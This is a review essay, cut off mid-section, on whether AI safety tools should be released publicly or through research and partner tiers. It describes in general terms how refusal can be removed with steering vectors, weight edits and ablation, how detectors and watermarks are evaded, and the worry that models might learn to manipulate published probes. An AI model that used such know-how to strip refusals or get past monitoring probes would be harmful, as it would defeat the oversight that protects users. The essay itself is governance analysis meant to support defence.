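Security engineers' standard reply to arguments for secrecy comes from the nineteenth-century Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Secret designs leak, and a defence that depends on one may fail all at once. By this reasoning, a detector that stops working when people can inspect it was never good, and its owner should publish it so that others can find its faults.

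The principle works for ciphers because the key is small, random and easy to replace. Someone who knows the whole design of a cipher with a 128-bit key still has $2^{128}$ possible keys to try, and if the key leaks, the owner picks another. A trained detector has no such key. Its security depends on which inputs it gets wrong, and anyone with a copy can look for those.

The nearest equivalent would be to publish the design and keep the trained weights secret. Leibowicz and colleagues expect this to make evasion considerably harder. But unlike a random key, the weights come from training data, so a rival who trains the same design on similar data will get a similar detector with some of the same weaknesses. Gowal and colleagues note that inputs that fool one model often fool another. Replacing compromised weights also means training a new detector, which may have the same weaknesses as the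 old one.

Watermarks fit the principle better, but only partly. The hidden message in a SynthID mark can depend on a private key, which makes forgery harder even if the rest of the system is public. The key doesn't prevent removal, because an evader can erase a mark without producing a valid message. Gowal and colleagues consider removal particularly easy once the models are open.

Leibowicz and colleagues add that people who fight fraud have often relied on keeping their methods secret for a while. For example, a bank doesn't tell customers exactly which spending patterns trigger a review. Even if criminals eventually work out the rule, it may stop much fraud before they do.

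Kerckhoffs's principle is still sound advice on how to test a detector. Developers should measure how well it performs against someone who has a copy, as Gowal and colleagues did when they tested their system against stronger attacks than they expected to face. If it does well, they can publish it. Otherwise, keeping it secret may delay evasion, but they should plan for a leak.

The value of secrecy also depends on whether anyone wants to evade the detector. Nobody is trying to evade a probe for formal prose, so its developer can publish the trained version at little risk. But many people want to evade a detector that platforms use against propaganda. For such detectors, Leibowicz and colleagues suggest reserving the best versions for rare, high-stakes cases and making weaker ones more widely available, which would put detection tools in more than one tier.

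### Detectors that fail without an attacker

Detectors can fail even when nobody is trying to evade them, though we have assumed so far that they work until someone attacks them. In 2020 Facebook ran a deepfake detection competition with a million-dollar prize. The entry that ranked first on videos Facebook had made for the competition was about 83% accurate. On videos from real users, its accuracy fell to about 57% and it ranked 905th. The best entry on users' videos was about 65% accurate, where guessing at random would give 50%. The users' videos differed from those the detectors had been trained on, but Leibowicz and colleagues stress that nobody had made them to evade detection.

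*Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) describes a failure inside a language model that was harder to notice. The small model answers questions about cause and effect in invented scenarios. In some scenarios, two things are correlated but neither causes the other. The model tends to answer from the correlation, even though its activations contain information about the true cause. Xun trained a probe to recognise these scenarios and switch on a correction.

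In calibration, the probe raised no false alarms on ordinary validation scenarios and caught half of the cases that needed correcting. (The paper's abstract gives this catch rate as zero, which the detailed account contradicts.) At a 50% catch rate, the probe should have fired about 1,200 times in the main test of 2,400 answers to new scenarios of the problem kind, but it never fired. On ordinary scenarios, where the correction could only do harm, it fired in 6.9 to 7.3% of answers.

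Xun's explanation is that the probe had learned what the problem scenarios in the calibration set looked like, and not what made them a problem. There were only nine of them among forty. Since the correction never ran, the system behaved exactly like the unmodified model, and its results on ordinary scenarios stayed normal. Xun at first concluded that the correction was running without helping, and found the real cause only by going through the records of individual answers. (Applying the correction to every answer later helped somewhat but fell well short of the target, so the probe was not the only weak part.)

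The experiment used artificial data and one model with 25.7 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the exact rates are weak evidence about larger systems. But the same kind of failure could occur wherever a detector controls when a safeguard runs. Xun recommends reporting how often the detector fires on the data it will process in use. Outsiders could measure this on their own data if the detector is public, but they depend on its owner to measure it if the detector is private.

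## What is lost when safety tools are restricted?

Restricting a safety tool keeps out defenders as well as attackers. Defenders use such tools to find and fix faults in models, and they include academics, auditors and companies that build on someone else's model. How much is lost depends on how many defenders the restriction excludes and whether they can do the same work another way. The case for openness depends largely on the claim that attackers find substitutes more easily than defenders do.

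### The defender's advantage

A technology has a defender's advantage if it helps people prevent harm more than it helps them cause it. *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (Hobbhahn, 2022) argues that many interpretability tools have this advantage if people use them well. The main reason given is that a developer who learns from a tool that a model is dangerous can act at once, for instance by switching it off, while someone who wants to use the same discovery to build a more powerful model still has to invent the improvement. Hobbhahn also thinks that safety work more or less requires understanding a model's internals, whereas developers can make models more capable by trial and error.

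He borrowed the idea from biosecurity. Some researchers make a virus more dangerous in order to learn how to defend against it. The dangerous virus then certainly exists, while the vaccine may never arrive, and someone could alter the virus to escape the vaccine anyway. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses is a safer project, because its developers don't need to create or identify a deadly strain. Interpretability resembles the broad vaccine in that researchers can develop general methods on small, harmless models. (Hobbhahn is not a biosecurity researcher and warns that his summary probably lacks nuance.)

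Hobbhahn allowed exceptions, because understanding one specific phenomenon very well may bring almost no defender's advantage. His example was Neel Nanda's analysis of grokking, in which a small network that has memorised its training examples abruptly learns the general rule behind them. Hobbhahn saw some chance that this work would eventually help developers train more capable models, but he still thought Nanda was right to publish it. Nanda replied that the work concerned toy models and that any such effect would be indirect and extremely hard to predict. Hobbhahn suggested sharing risky results with a select group, which amounts to a restricted tier.

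He had in mind the harm of faster progress towards powerful AI. When the harm is an attack on a model's refusals, his first reason is weaker, because a library that locates refusal and also contains editing modules leaves an attacker little further work. His second reason is stronger, because some ways of removing refusals require no knowledge of the model's internals, while a developer has few ways other than studying those internals to check whether refusals will hold.

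A contrasting thought experiment imagines a sealed laboratory that studies only interpretability. Its researchers can read everyone else's work but release none of their own. If the laboratory stays sealed, no other developer can use its findings to make a model safer. If it instead shares them with a few trusted companies, those companies may use them to build more powerful models. If it publishes them, everyone can do the same. Even a sealed laboratory could speed up AI progress if it trains large models of its own.

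This argument assumes that interpretability makes models more capable faster than it makes them easier to control, and there was little evidence for this. The thought experiment's author conceded that developers seemed mostly to ignore interpretability findings or get little use from them. But the argument exposes a weakness in partner-only access. If the partners are leading AI companies, the tools go to the organisations with the greatest means and incentive to build more powerful models with them.

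The same author also ranked research by danger, in nearly the reverse order of the proposed tiers. Research that reveals more about a model without giving people a reliable way to change it ranked as more dangerous than research that helps people steer it. People worried about losing control of AI want developers to get better at steering, the same ability that people worried about criminals want to restrict.

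Another objection to publication, from Peter S. Park's reply to Hobbhahn, is that future AI systems will probably train on the whole internet, so they may learn how each published tool works and how to manipulate it. He proposed an encrypted or offline library for researchers. His objection applies to detectors at least as much as to editing tools, so it counts against the public tier. However, a model that knew how a probe worked would also have to control its own activations to defeat it, and Park offered no evidence that models could do that.

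### Access and abandoned projects

The main early evidence on what is lost through restriction is about access to models rather than tools, though the two are hard to separate for hosted models. Bucknall and Trager classified 66 safety papers published since 2020. Researchers at AI companies and similar laboratories worked on their own organisation's models in 26 of 37 papers. Academics did so in one of 18, and most often used models that anyone could download. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied solely on a developer's commercial interface.

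Bucknall and Trager also interviewed twelve researchers. Seven, all academics, said access often determined whether they pursued a project. One said their laboratory had "just settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". Another wanted to study how models change with further training but needed a practical way to train them, and the largest open models were too expensive and complicated to train.

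The study probably overstates how much of the field works inside companies, because its search for papers began with the publications of five AI organisations and then added work that cited them. It also can't show how many projects researchers have dropped overall, since abandoned projects don't produce papers. Interpretability needs the deepest access of any area in the study, but in 2023 lack of access to large models was not yet holding it back, because its methods were too immature to run on the largest models and so most researchers were using toy models.

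By 2025, limited access to models had begun to affect interpretability research too. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) reported that research on reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering, had concentrated on the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1. OpenAI had released reasoning models earlier, but outsiders could not examine their internals. Bau and colleagues have an interest in wider access, since Bau directs a research service that provides it and two of the others co-founded organisations that build interpretability tools. However, their claim concerns specific models, so it is easier to check than a general complaint about access.

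Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, still have very limited access to models' internals, according to two 2026 papers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that evaluators can often only query a model and read its output, and that they tend to get days rather than weeks for testing. Two of them, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also notes some improvement, with longer evaluations and access to models' written reasoning in some recent cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), however, reports that evaluators rarely, if ever, see models' written reasoning.

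Restricting safety tools may leave outsiders further behind leading AI companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these companies already have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release models able to do AI research. Half expected companies to keep these models internal, and a fifth expected public release.

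Making safety tools public would not by itself give outsiders the means to study strong models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which random guessing would score about 25%. Much stronger open-weight models were available by then. Hardware and engineering costs probably explain part of this, though some researchers may have chosen weak models because small circuits are easier to map. An outsider without computing power may gain less from a free tool than from a restricted service that also runs the model.

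### Does restriction push people elsewhere?

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting models can move risk elsewhere instead of reducing it. If nobody offers a supervised alternative, he expects people to use unapproved software, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to suppliers outside Western regulation, which leaves authorities seeing less of what people are doing. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

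These cases show that people get around restrictions, but not that the restrictions made matters worse. Buyers might have imported far more chips without export controls, and employees might have used the prohibited tools even more if there had been no ban. Gomes claims only that displacement may offset the benefit of a restriction, and he accepts that limiting access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities.

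Part of his argument applies more strongly to tools than to models. He observes that export controls work fairly well on physical goods, but that governments failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because people could copy the code. People can copy model weights too, but without a copy, developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A localisation tool is far cheaper to recreate. The formula for attribution patching fits on one line, and a competent programmer who has read the paper can write the rest. Restricting a tool after publishing its method will therefore stop few skilled people.

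With hosted models, however, a copy of the tool is useless without access to the model's internals. Refusing that access prevents both attackers and defenders from using the tool, barring theft. Defenders can study another model instead, as researchers did with DeepSeek R1, but their findings may not apply to the model they wanted to examine.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes proposes building safeguards into chips, including signed records of training runs above a certain size. This remedy is poorly suited to tools. CircuitKIT's search for a refusal circuit took less than five minutes on a small model and involved no training run, so such a system would not record it. But his broader point that restrictions need a supervised alternative still applies. A research tier could be that alternative if people can get into it.

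### A break-even calculation

Suppose 100 people would misuse a tool and 1,000 would use it for defence, and the developer requires approval for access. Ninety of the misusers could do the same harm with a substitute, so the requirement stops 10. It also keeps out 200 of the defenders. The requirement does more good than harm only if preventing one misuse is worth more than $200/10 = 20$ lost defensive uses.

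In general, the gate is worthwhile if

$$\frac{H}{B} > \frac{L}{M(1-s)}$$

where $H$ is the harm done by one misuse, $B$ is the benefit of one defensive use, $L$ is the number of defenders turned away, $M$ is the number of would-be misusers, and $s$ is the share of misusers who have a substitute.

| Misusers with a substitute | Misuses prevented | Defensive uses that one prevented misuse must be worth |
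|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 2 |
| 50% | 50 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 20 |
| 99% | 1 | 200 |

The level of harm needed to justify a restriction only doubles as the share of misusers who have a substitute rises from 0 to 50%, but it grows tenfold as the share rises from 90% to 99%. "Almost everyone" has a substitute is therefore too vague a claim to show whether the restriction is justified. If every misuser has one, the restriction prevents no misuse, and no level of harm can justify it.

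Whether a gate is worthwhile also depends on how severe the harm is. If a misuse does five times as much harm as a defensive use does good, the gate is worthwhile only while fewer than 60% of misusers have substitutes. That limit rises to 98% at a hundred times the harm and 99.8% at a thousand times. A gate that stops one attacker in a hundred could therefore be worth having on a tool that might contribute to mass deaths, but not on one that makes a chatbot give rude replies.

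The calculation so far assumes that none of the 200 defenders has a substitute. If 90% of them do, the gate blocks only 20 defensive uses, and is justified if preventing one misuse is worth at least two of them. Substitutes cancel out if defenders and misusers can find them equally easily, but often they can't. A criminal can use a modified model from an anonymous account, whereas a university researcher may need approved software, a valid licence and results that other people can check.

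Averages can be misleading for both misusers and defenders. The misusers whom the gate stops may be less skilled than those who get round it, so $H$ should be the harm that the 10 who are stopped would have done, not the average over all 100. Among defenders, a few people may account for most of the benefit. If only one of the 1,000 would have found a serious flaw, a gate that turned away 200 at random would have a 20% chance of excluding that person. Real gates don't choose at random, but careful selection may not help much with discoveries that nobody expects. *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that choosing outside researchers by priority fields may overlook unforeseen contributions.

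### Who gets turned away

Existing programmes that give academics access to AI models give some idea of whom a research tier would exclude. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten that were offering accounts, credits or computing time in September 2026. Five accepted only certain types of institution. In eight or nine, the public terms did not show that an award winner could use the award as intended without further action by their institution. That count includes unclear cases as well as definite obstacles, and it comes from two AI-assisted readings of the terms that often disagreed about individual programmes.

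Lavinda also describes leading a university research team, including supervised students, that was awarded 25 accounts. The university required a review even for free AI products, so Lavinda requested one, but 18 days later had received an automatic ticket and no substantive reply. One case can't show how common such delays are, but it does show that passing the developer's checks may not be enough. A large university with staff who review AI tools and an existing contract with the developer could probably settle such a request quickly, so even a tier with the same rules for everyone would favour large institutions. Students will often depend on a supervisor's application, and independent researchers may have nobody to apply through.

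According to a count cited by Gomes, only 39 countries had public cloud data centres, and only 30 had ones with the processors that AI requires. Researchers elsewhere rely on foreign services or on models small enough to run on ordinary machines. If safety tools were also available only through a foreign company's service, a change in the company's rules or its government's export policy could end these researchers' work.

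An AI company may decide whether its own critics get access. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outside access still depends on the developer's discretion. This discretion is not evidence that companies have turned critics away, but refusing someone for being a critic would be hard to distinguish from refusing them because of a weak proposal or a shortage of staff. Bucknall and Trager suggest leaving these decisions to a board that is independent of the company's own research.

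### Checking and shaping the findings

Restricted access makes findings harder to check even when researchers publish them. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) that even comparing closed models' behaviour requires the developer to let researchers choose an exact version and keep it available. In one test, the ability of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to recognise prime numbers changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI no longer offers either version of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat that part of the test.

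Restricting a tool makes results obtained with it harder to check, since its owner can change or withdraw it. For example, Seth and colleagues attributed the ACDC method's poor score on GPT-2 Small to a size limit. Anyone who doubts this can change the limit and rerun the test, because the library and the model are public. If only partners could use the library, other readers would have to trust the explanation or write their own version of the tool, which might differ in a way that affects the result.

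A gatekeeper can also influence findings without turning anyone away. Bucknall and Trager warn that seemingly minor decisions about a research interface can greatly affect the research done with it. Researchers who can patch attention heads but not MLP blocks will find circuits made of attention heads, whatever the MLP blocks are doing. An evaluator with only three days will miss faults that take a month to find. Bucknall and Trager also recommend that developers share sensitive details only with highly trusted researchers who agree not to pass them on, but they acknowledge that this could stop those researchers from publishing results that depend on the details.

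Deeper and longer access reduces some of these problems. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who can examine a model's internals are less likely to miss dangerous capabilities, and that lasting access to the same version lets outsiders repeat a test, so a developer can't report only its best runs. But an evaluator with that much access could leak security details or misuse a model that has no safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal controls can probably contain these risks. A developer unwilling to take them can still publish the tool's code, which would let outsiders test the method on an open-weight model even if only approved researchers could run it on the hosted one.

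## How can access be divided into public, research and partner tiers?

The original proposal labels tools as detection, localisation or intervention, but these categories overlap. Activation patching is both localisation and intervention, and researchers routinely check circuits by ablation, so a research tier that excluded intervention would exclude most localisation too.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example that is both a measurement and an intervention. They ran a language model on "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and copied one activation from an early layer. They then ran the model on the same sentence about the Louvre, replacing the original activation with the copied one, and the model output "Rome" instead of "Paris". The result shows that the activation carried information about the landmark's location, but the replacement also made the model produce a false statement.

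The label "detection" is no more reliable, since a published probe for refusal doubles as a rough steering tool.

### Criteria for a tier

It is useful to divide access into tiers by what someone could do with it and whether the operator (the organisation that grants it) could still stop them.

A patched activation lasts for one run, while a weight edit stays until someone reverses it. NNsight, a Python library by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, also allows changes that fall between the two. An example on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, shows it creating an edited version of a model that keeps its change across runs and leaves the original intact. The operator should also consider what outputs the user keeps. If someone disables refusal on a hosted model for a single run and receives a page of harmful instructions, they still have the page after the model returns to normal.

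An altered model is much more dangerous if it can leave the operator's system. A developer can edit a model on its own server, measure the effect and erase the edit with little risk to anyone, but if the edited model is in a downloadable file, any number of people can obtain it.

The same tool may belong in different tiers depending on the model it is used on. A tool that disables refusal could help a would-be poisoner if used on a leading model, but not if used on a model that is weak in chemistry.

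The operator should also compare the tool with what people already have. A new steering vector against refusal adds almost nothing if people have already modified the model thousands of times. The comparison should include defenders, since restricting access does little harm if few of them need the tool.

An operator has to be more cautious about granting access that it can't withdraw. It can grant access to a hosted service on moderate evidence, because it can close the account if something goes wrong. A published file can't be taken back, so the operator needs stronger evidence before releasing one.

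Under these criteria, access belongs in the partner tier if it lets someone keep or freely use an altered version of a capable model and adds much to what is already available. Temporary changes that yield only measurements fit the research tier. Tools that change nothing or add little can go in the public tier. An unsure operator should start with the narrower tier, because it can always publish later.

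### One laboratory's tools, allocated twice

Suppose a laboratory has studied refusal in two models. One is a popular open-weight model, and people already share versions of it with weakened refusals. The other is the laboratory's own hosted model, which is more capable, and no outsider has its weights.

For each model, the laboratory has a scanner that sends test prompts and counts refusals, a probe trained to predict refusals from the model's activations, and a circuit map of the components behind refusal. It also has steering vectors that raise or lower refusal, a module for editing weights, and an edited model with weaker refusals, which the laboratory made to test whether its output filters work without relying on the model's refusals.

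| Item | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Public | Public, with a limit on tests |
| Trained probe | Public | Research; the server runs it and returns scores |
| Circuit map | Public | Research, with a public summary |
| Steering vectors | Public | Research if users get only scores; partner if they read the steered model's replies |
| Editing module | Public | Research if the server erases the edit after measuring it; otherwise partner |
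| Edited model | Partner | Partner, through the server, with no copy |

Anyone could write the scanner, since it needs only the model's text. The limit on the hosted model slows down people who would use the scanner to search for prompts that get past the model's refusals. The laboratory should also keep some test prompts private so it can tell whether a model has merely learned to pass the public ones.

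The probe and the steering vectors for the open-weight model both have to be in the public tier. Anyone with the weights can compute a steering vector, and people who lack the skill can download a model that has already been modified. Restricting these items would burden researchers and stop almost nobody else. The circuit map is public for the same reason.

Publishing the probe and the map for the hosted model is harmless as long as the weights stay secure. But the laboratory could not recall either file if the weights were stolen, and outsiders would gain little from a probe they can't run. Running the probe on the server gives researchers its readings, which are the useful part. A public summary of the circuit, such as which layers matter most, would at least let other scientists compare it with their own results.

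The laboratory controls who may run the editing module's code on the hosted model. The code is general-purpose, and libraries such as CircuitKIT already include something similar.

For the open-weight model, only the edited model stays restricted. It runs without further work, and its main difference from the original is that it complies with requests the original refuses. Releasing it would add little to the modified versions already in circulation, but very few defenders need it, and the laboratory can send it to those who ask. By the break-even calculation, the restriction excludes so few defenders that preventing even one or two misuses would justify it.

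Three tiers are workable for refusal on the hosted model, but there is little left to restrict on the open-weight one. With a new open-weight model that nobody had modified yet, withholding the probe, map and vectors might gain some time, but only until someone with the weights repeated the work. For a harmless behaviour such as formal prose, the laboratory could publish nearly everything about both models.

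### Experiments without the weights

A research tier for a hosted model depends on structured access to its internals. NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service funded by the US National Science Foundation, already provide this for open-weight models. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) describes the aim as letting researchers examine and modify a large model "without taking custody" of it.

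The researcher writes ordinary Python code. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' published design, NNsight turns this code into an intervention graph rather than running it immediately. The graph lists operations and the connections between them. Some connections, called getters, read values from the model's computation, and others, called setters, write values into it. In the Louvre experiment, a getter reads the activation from the Colosseum sentence, a setter writes it into the run on the Louvre sentence, and another getter reads the scores for the next word.

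NNsight saves the graph in a plain-text format and sends it to NDIF, where the model is already loaded. The server inserts the graph's operations at the right points in the model's computation and sends back only the values the researcher marked for saving. The graph can't contain a loop. For example, a researcher can't read a value from layer 20 and write it into layer 5 of the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 5.

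Many NDIF users can share one copy of the model, since each graph applies only to its own run. Garçon, a system that Anthropic built for its own researchers, accepts arbitrary code, so every user needs a separate copy. An operator would find it harder to supervise than NDIF because it would have to anticipate what that code might do. Petals, another shared system, sends activations to the user's computer, which can alter them and send them back. It would also be harder to supervise, because the operator couldn't see what the experiment does on the user's computer.

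Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed the graph mainly to save computing costs and engineering work, but an operator could also use it to enforce tiers. Before running a graph, the server could check it against the user's permissions. A user with permission only to run probes could use getters but not setters. Someone approved for patching could use setters on particular layers and prompts. NNsight also supports weight updates and fine-tuning, which the operator could block altogether.

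The server could also restrict what it returns. In their speed tests, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues computed patching results on the server and returned only those results, to avoid sending large activations over the network. An operator could require this for the research tier. The operator would also have to limit which scores users receive, because a full list of next-word scores reveals what the altered model would write.

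Bau suggests limiting the total amount of data that leaves the service, so that copying the weights would take months or years. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. If the service sent out at most two gigabytes a day to all users together, a thief who used the whole allowance would need 405 days. Honest researchers would hardly notice the limit, because ten thousand patching scores take up only 40 kilobytes at four bytes each. But a steering vector of 16,000 numbers, at about 32 kilobytes, would also fit within the limit, so the operator has to check the kind of data as well as the amount.

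Checking the graph cannot establish why someone wants the result, because a setter that strengthens refusal may differ from one that weakens it only by a minus sign.

NDIF's access rules ration computing time and don't serve as a security gate of this kind. NDIF's *Get Started* offers a free key for open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the publicly funded computing to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. The rules don't restrict the tool itself, since the same code runs on a laptop or on NDIF, as PyPI's *nnsight* explains. NDIF doesn't offer proprietary models such as Claude, although Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could adopt the system without giving up their weights.

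### From application to revocation

Suppose a doctoral student wants to patch a hosted model to test a suspected deception circuit. The operator must first verify the student's identity. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) suggests using existing services such as Stripe Identity or ORCID, a registry of researchers, at a one-time cost of less than $2 per user. The check creates a record for later investigations and may deter some misuse. But ORCID alone is weak evidence because anyone can register, so the operator should also ask the university to confirm that the student works there.

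Checking the purpose takes more work than checking identity. The student's application should name the model version, the behaviour, the layers to patch and the results needed. A reviewer can turn this plan into permissions for setters on layers 10 to 20, prompts about deception, and scores for a few named words. A student who lied would gain only those permissions. Identity checks for a thousand applicants would cost under $2,000, but at two hours each, reviewing their applications would take 2,000 hours, more than one person's working year.

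A contract should forbid the student from sharing restricted data and specify which results they may publish. It should also bind the university, because a student could not pay for serious damage and the university can discipline its members. Contracts are hard to enforce once the other party has a copy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition in the licence. On a hosted service, the operator can back up the contract with technical limits.

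These limits should cover the number of experiments and the amount of data returned. They should apply both to each account and to the service as a whole, since one person may control several accounts.

Logging is easier than usual because each intervention graph fully describes the experiment. The operator can store it with the student's name and the model version and rerun it if a question arises. Other scientists could use it to check a published result. But the operator can also see from the log what researchers are working on before they publish. Bau notes that application developers may similarly not want to reveal their work to a model company that competes with them, and proposes neutral hosts. Wybitul warns of surveillance and leaks when a system links real names to requests.

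Someone then has to review the logs. Software could compare every graph with the approved plan and flag an experiment on layer 30 or a prompt about weapons. The student may have a new hypothesis, so a flag shouldn't lead straight to a ban. Wybitul proposes graduated responses, in which the system refuses clear violations and tightens restrictions after repeated ones. In a borderline case, it produces the result but logs more detail and withholds the result from the user until someone has reviewed it.

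To revoke access, the operator cancels the student's key, stops any running experiments and deletes any edited copies on the server. The operator can't recover what the student has already downloaded, so revocation is far more effective if the service has returned only scores than if it has returned vectors or edited weights.

### Three published schemes

Wybitul's scheme controls access to a model's answers, not to the tools for studying the model. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof a user must give for each. The system would then classify each answer and check whether the user has the credentials for its category. In Wybitul's biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing technique CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

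Verification is meant to stop people from splitting a dangerous question into several innocent-looking ones. It would also let specialists get answers the model now refuses to give. If a provider asks for verification only on requests it would otherwise refuse, no legitimate user loses anything. Similarly, a company that now gives nobody access to its model's activations could offer them to verified researchers without making anyone worse off. Moving a public software library behind an identity check, however, would take away access that people already have.

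Wybitul estimates that a check on every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. This is an average over all users. Most of a virologist's questions might trigger the check, but they would have to verify only once if the verification lasts. Nobody has tested the scheme as a whole. It also relies on certificates that some countries don't issue, so Wybitul suggests manual approval for researchers who can't get one.

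Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, sort whole AI systems into three tiers: learning, exploration and frontier. They rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and a combined measure of intended use and demonstrated safety. The highest rating sets the tier:

$$T = \max\{T_C,\ T_A,\ T_D,\ T_S\}$$

A teaching assistant might be rated 1 for use and safety, 2 for capability and 1 for consequences. If it can also act for long periods without supervision, its autonomy rating may be 3, which would put it in the frontier tier even if it is called educational.

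That rule also works well for tools, because a laboratory shouldn't be able to move an editing module into the public tier by calling it a teaching aid. It is also compatible with Wybitul's scheme. A tool's capabilities would determine its tier, and a user's verified identity and purpose would determine whether they could access that tier.

Assigning each tool to a tier by its highest rating on any criterion would be too strict, though. An editing module for a popular open-weight model would go to partners only because it makes lasting changes, even though equivalent code is public. Toh and Jain propose giving auditors structured access in both the exploration and frontier tiers, rather than a tier of their own, and having an independent body assign systems to tiers. Their paper is a governance proposal and includes no trial.

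The third scheme controls what a model knows. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which the technology company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. They add a small module for each sensitive subject beside every MLP block, so that the layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

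Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input, $E_1$ is the main block and the other $E_i$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off, and the main block is always on. Training on virology papers always updates the virology module, but it updates the main weights on only some of the papers (about half, in the experiment on real dual-use text). Virology knowledge therefore tends to collect in the module, and the developer can remove much of it by setting that module's $m_i$ to 0. This is an ablation, which the original proposal reserves for partners but which serves here as the safeguard.

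Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with training a separate model for each combination of subjects, using data that excluded the unwanted ones. They scored each model on a subject by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text on that subject equally well. In a test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.61 on one topic with its module off, and a model that had never trained on the topic scored 0.65. Neither score is near zero, probably because general knowledge of language is enough to predict much of any story. On topics left switched on, the averages were 0.95 for GRAM and 0.96 for separate training.

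They then trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Switching off a module again worked about as well as leaving its subject out of the training data. The removal also held up after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of the missing subject, while the same fine-tuning mostly reversed a method that suppresses knowledge after the model has learned it. An attacker with much more data could probably recover part of the knowledge, and Roland and colleagues expect the same even for models that never saw it.

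GRAM did better than filtering when half the training text had no subject labels. Its average score on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering (lower is better), because filtering let unlabelled virology papers into the general training data. This matters because nobody can label all of a large model's training text accurately.

In tests from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between GRAM models with a module off and ordinary models grew with size. But Roland and colleagues caution in a blog post that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes and measured text prediction rather than whether a model could help with a real task. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used GRAM in any production model and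 may never do so.

GRAM is a method for models, but it could also make intervention tools safer to share. If someone disables refusal in a model without its virology module, the resulting model complies with requests but has less knowledge of virology. A developer might therefore let approved researchers experiment on refusal in a copy without the sensitive modules, and reserve the full model for partners. Nobody has tested this arrangement. It would do little against fraud or harassment, which require only ordinary knowledge, and it would fail wherever dangerous knowledge is too closely tied to general science to separate.

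### Where the gates fail

Every form of enforcement described above depends on the operator running the model. Toh and Jain point out that a developer can monitor the use of a hosted model, limit requests, update safeguards and withdraw the model, but can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. A careful developer can't stop others from releasing downloadable models, and Özcan and colleagues note that one company may publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Toh and Jain expect some developers to publish models regardless of the rules, and claim only that tiers would make the spread of leading models slower and more expensive.

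Restricting access to a tool fails if other people can rebuild it or run their own copy. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published the code for both NNsight and NDIF's server, so an organisation with enough hardware can run its own service without NDIF's rules. A skilled programmer can also rebuild a tool from its paper, so a laboratory that wants to restrict a method has to do so before publishing. After publication, it can still restrict its trained probes, vectors and edited models, but if the underlying model's weights are open, other people can make their own.

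Shared credentials are a problem even for a well-run hosted service, because an access key doesn't identify the person using it. Keys that expire quickly, a second sign-in step and alerts when a key is used from two places at once all make sharing harder. Faster approvals would also help, because some sharing will be innocent, such as a supervisor lending a key to a student who has waited weeks for approval.

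The narrow permissions in the student's plan limit the damage from a stolen key. Before the operator noticed and cancelled the key, a thief could patch only the approved layers and receive only a few scores. A thief with a partner's key could question the edited model and keep its answers.

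## How have AI safety tools been released in practice?

No organisation appears to have adopted the public, research and partner tiers as a single policy, though several developers have used parts of the idea. They have mostly published their tools, including ones that change a model's behaviour, but restricted dangerous examples or test answers. The closest match to the original proposal was a commercial service that hid some of a model's internals from ordinary customers.

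### Goodfire's Ember

Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, launched Ember in December 2024. Ember let customers read and change the internals of two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, while the models ran on Goodfire's servers. Early users included the Japanese internet company Rakuten and two organisations that test AI models, Apollo Research and Haize Labs.

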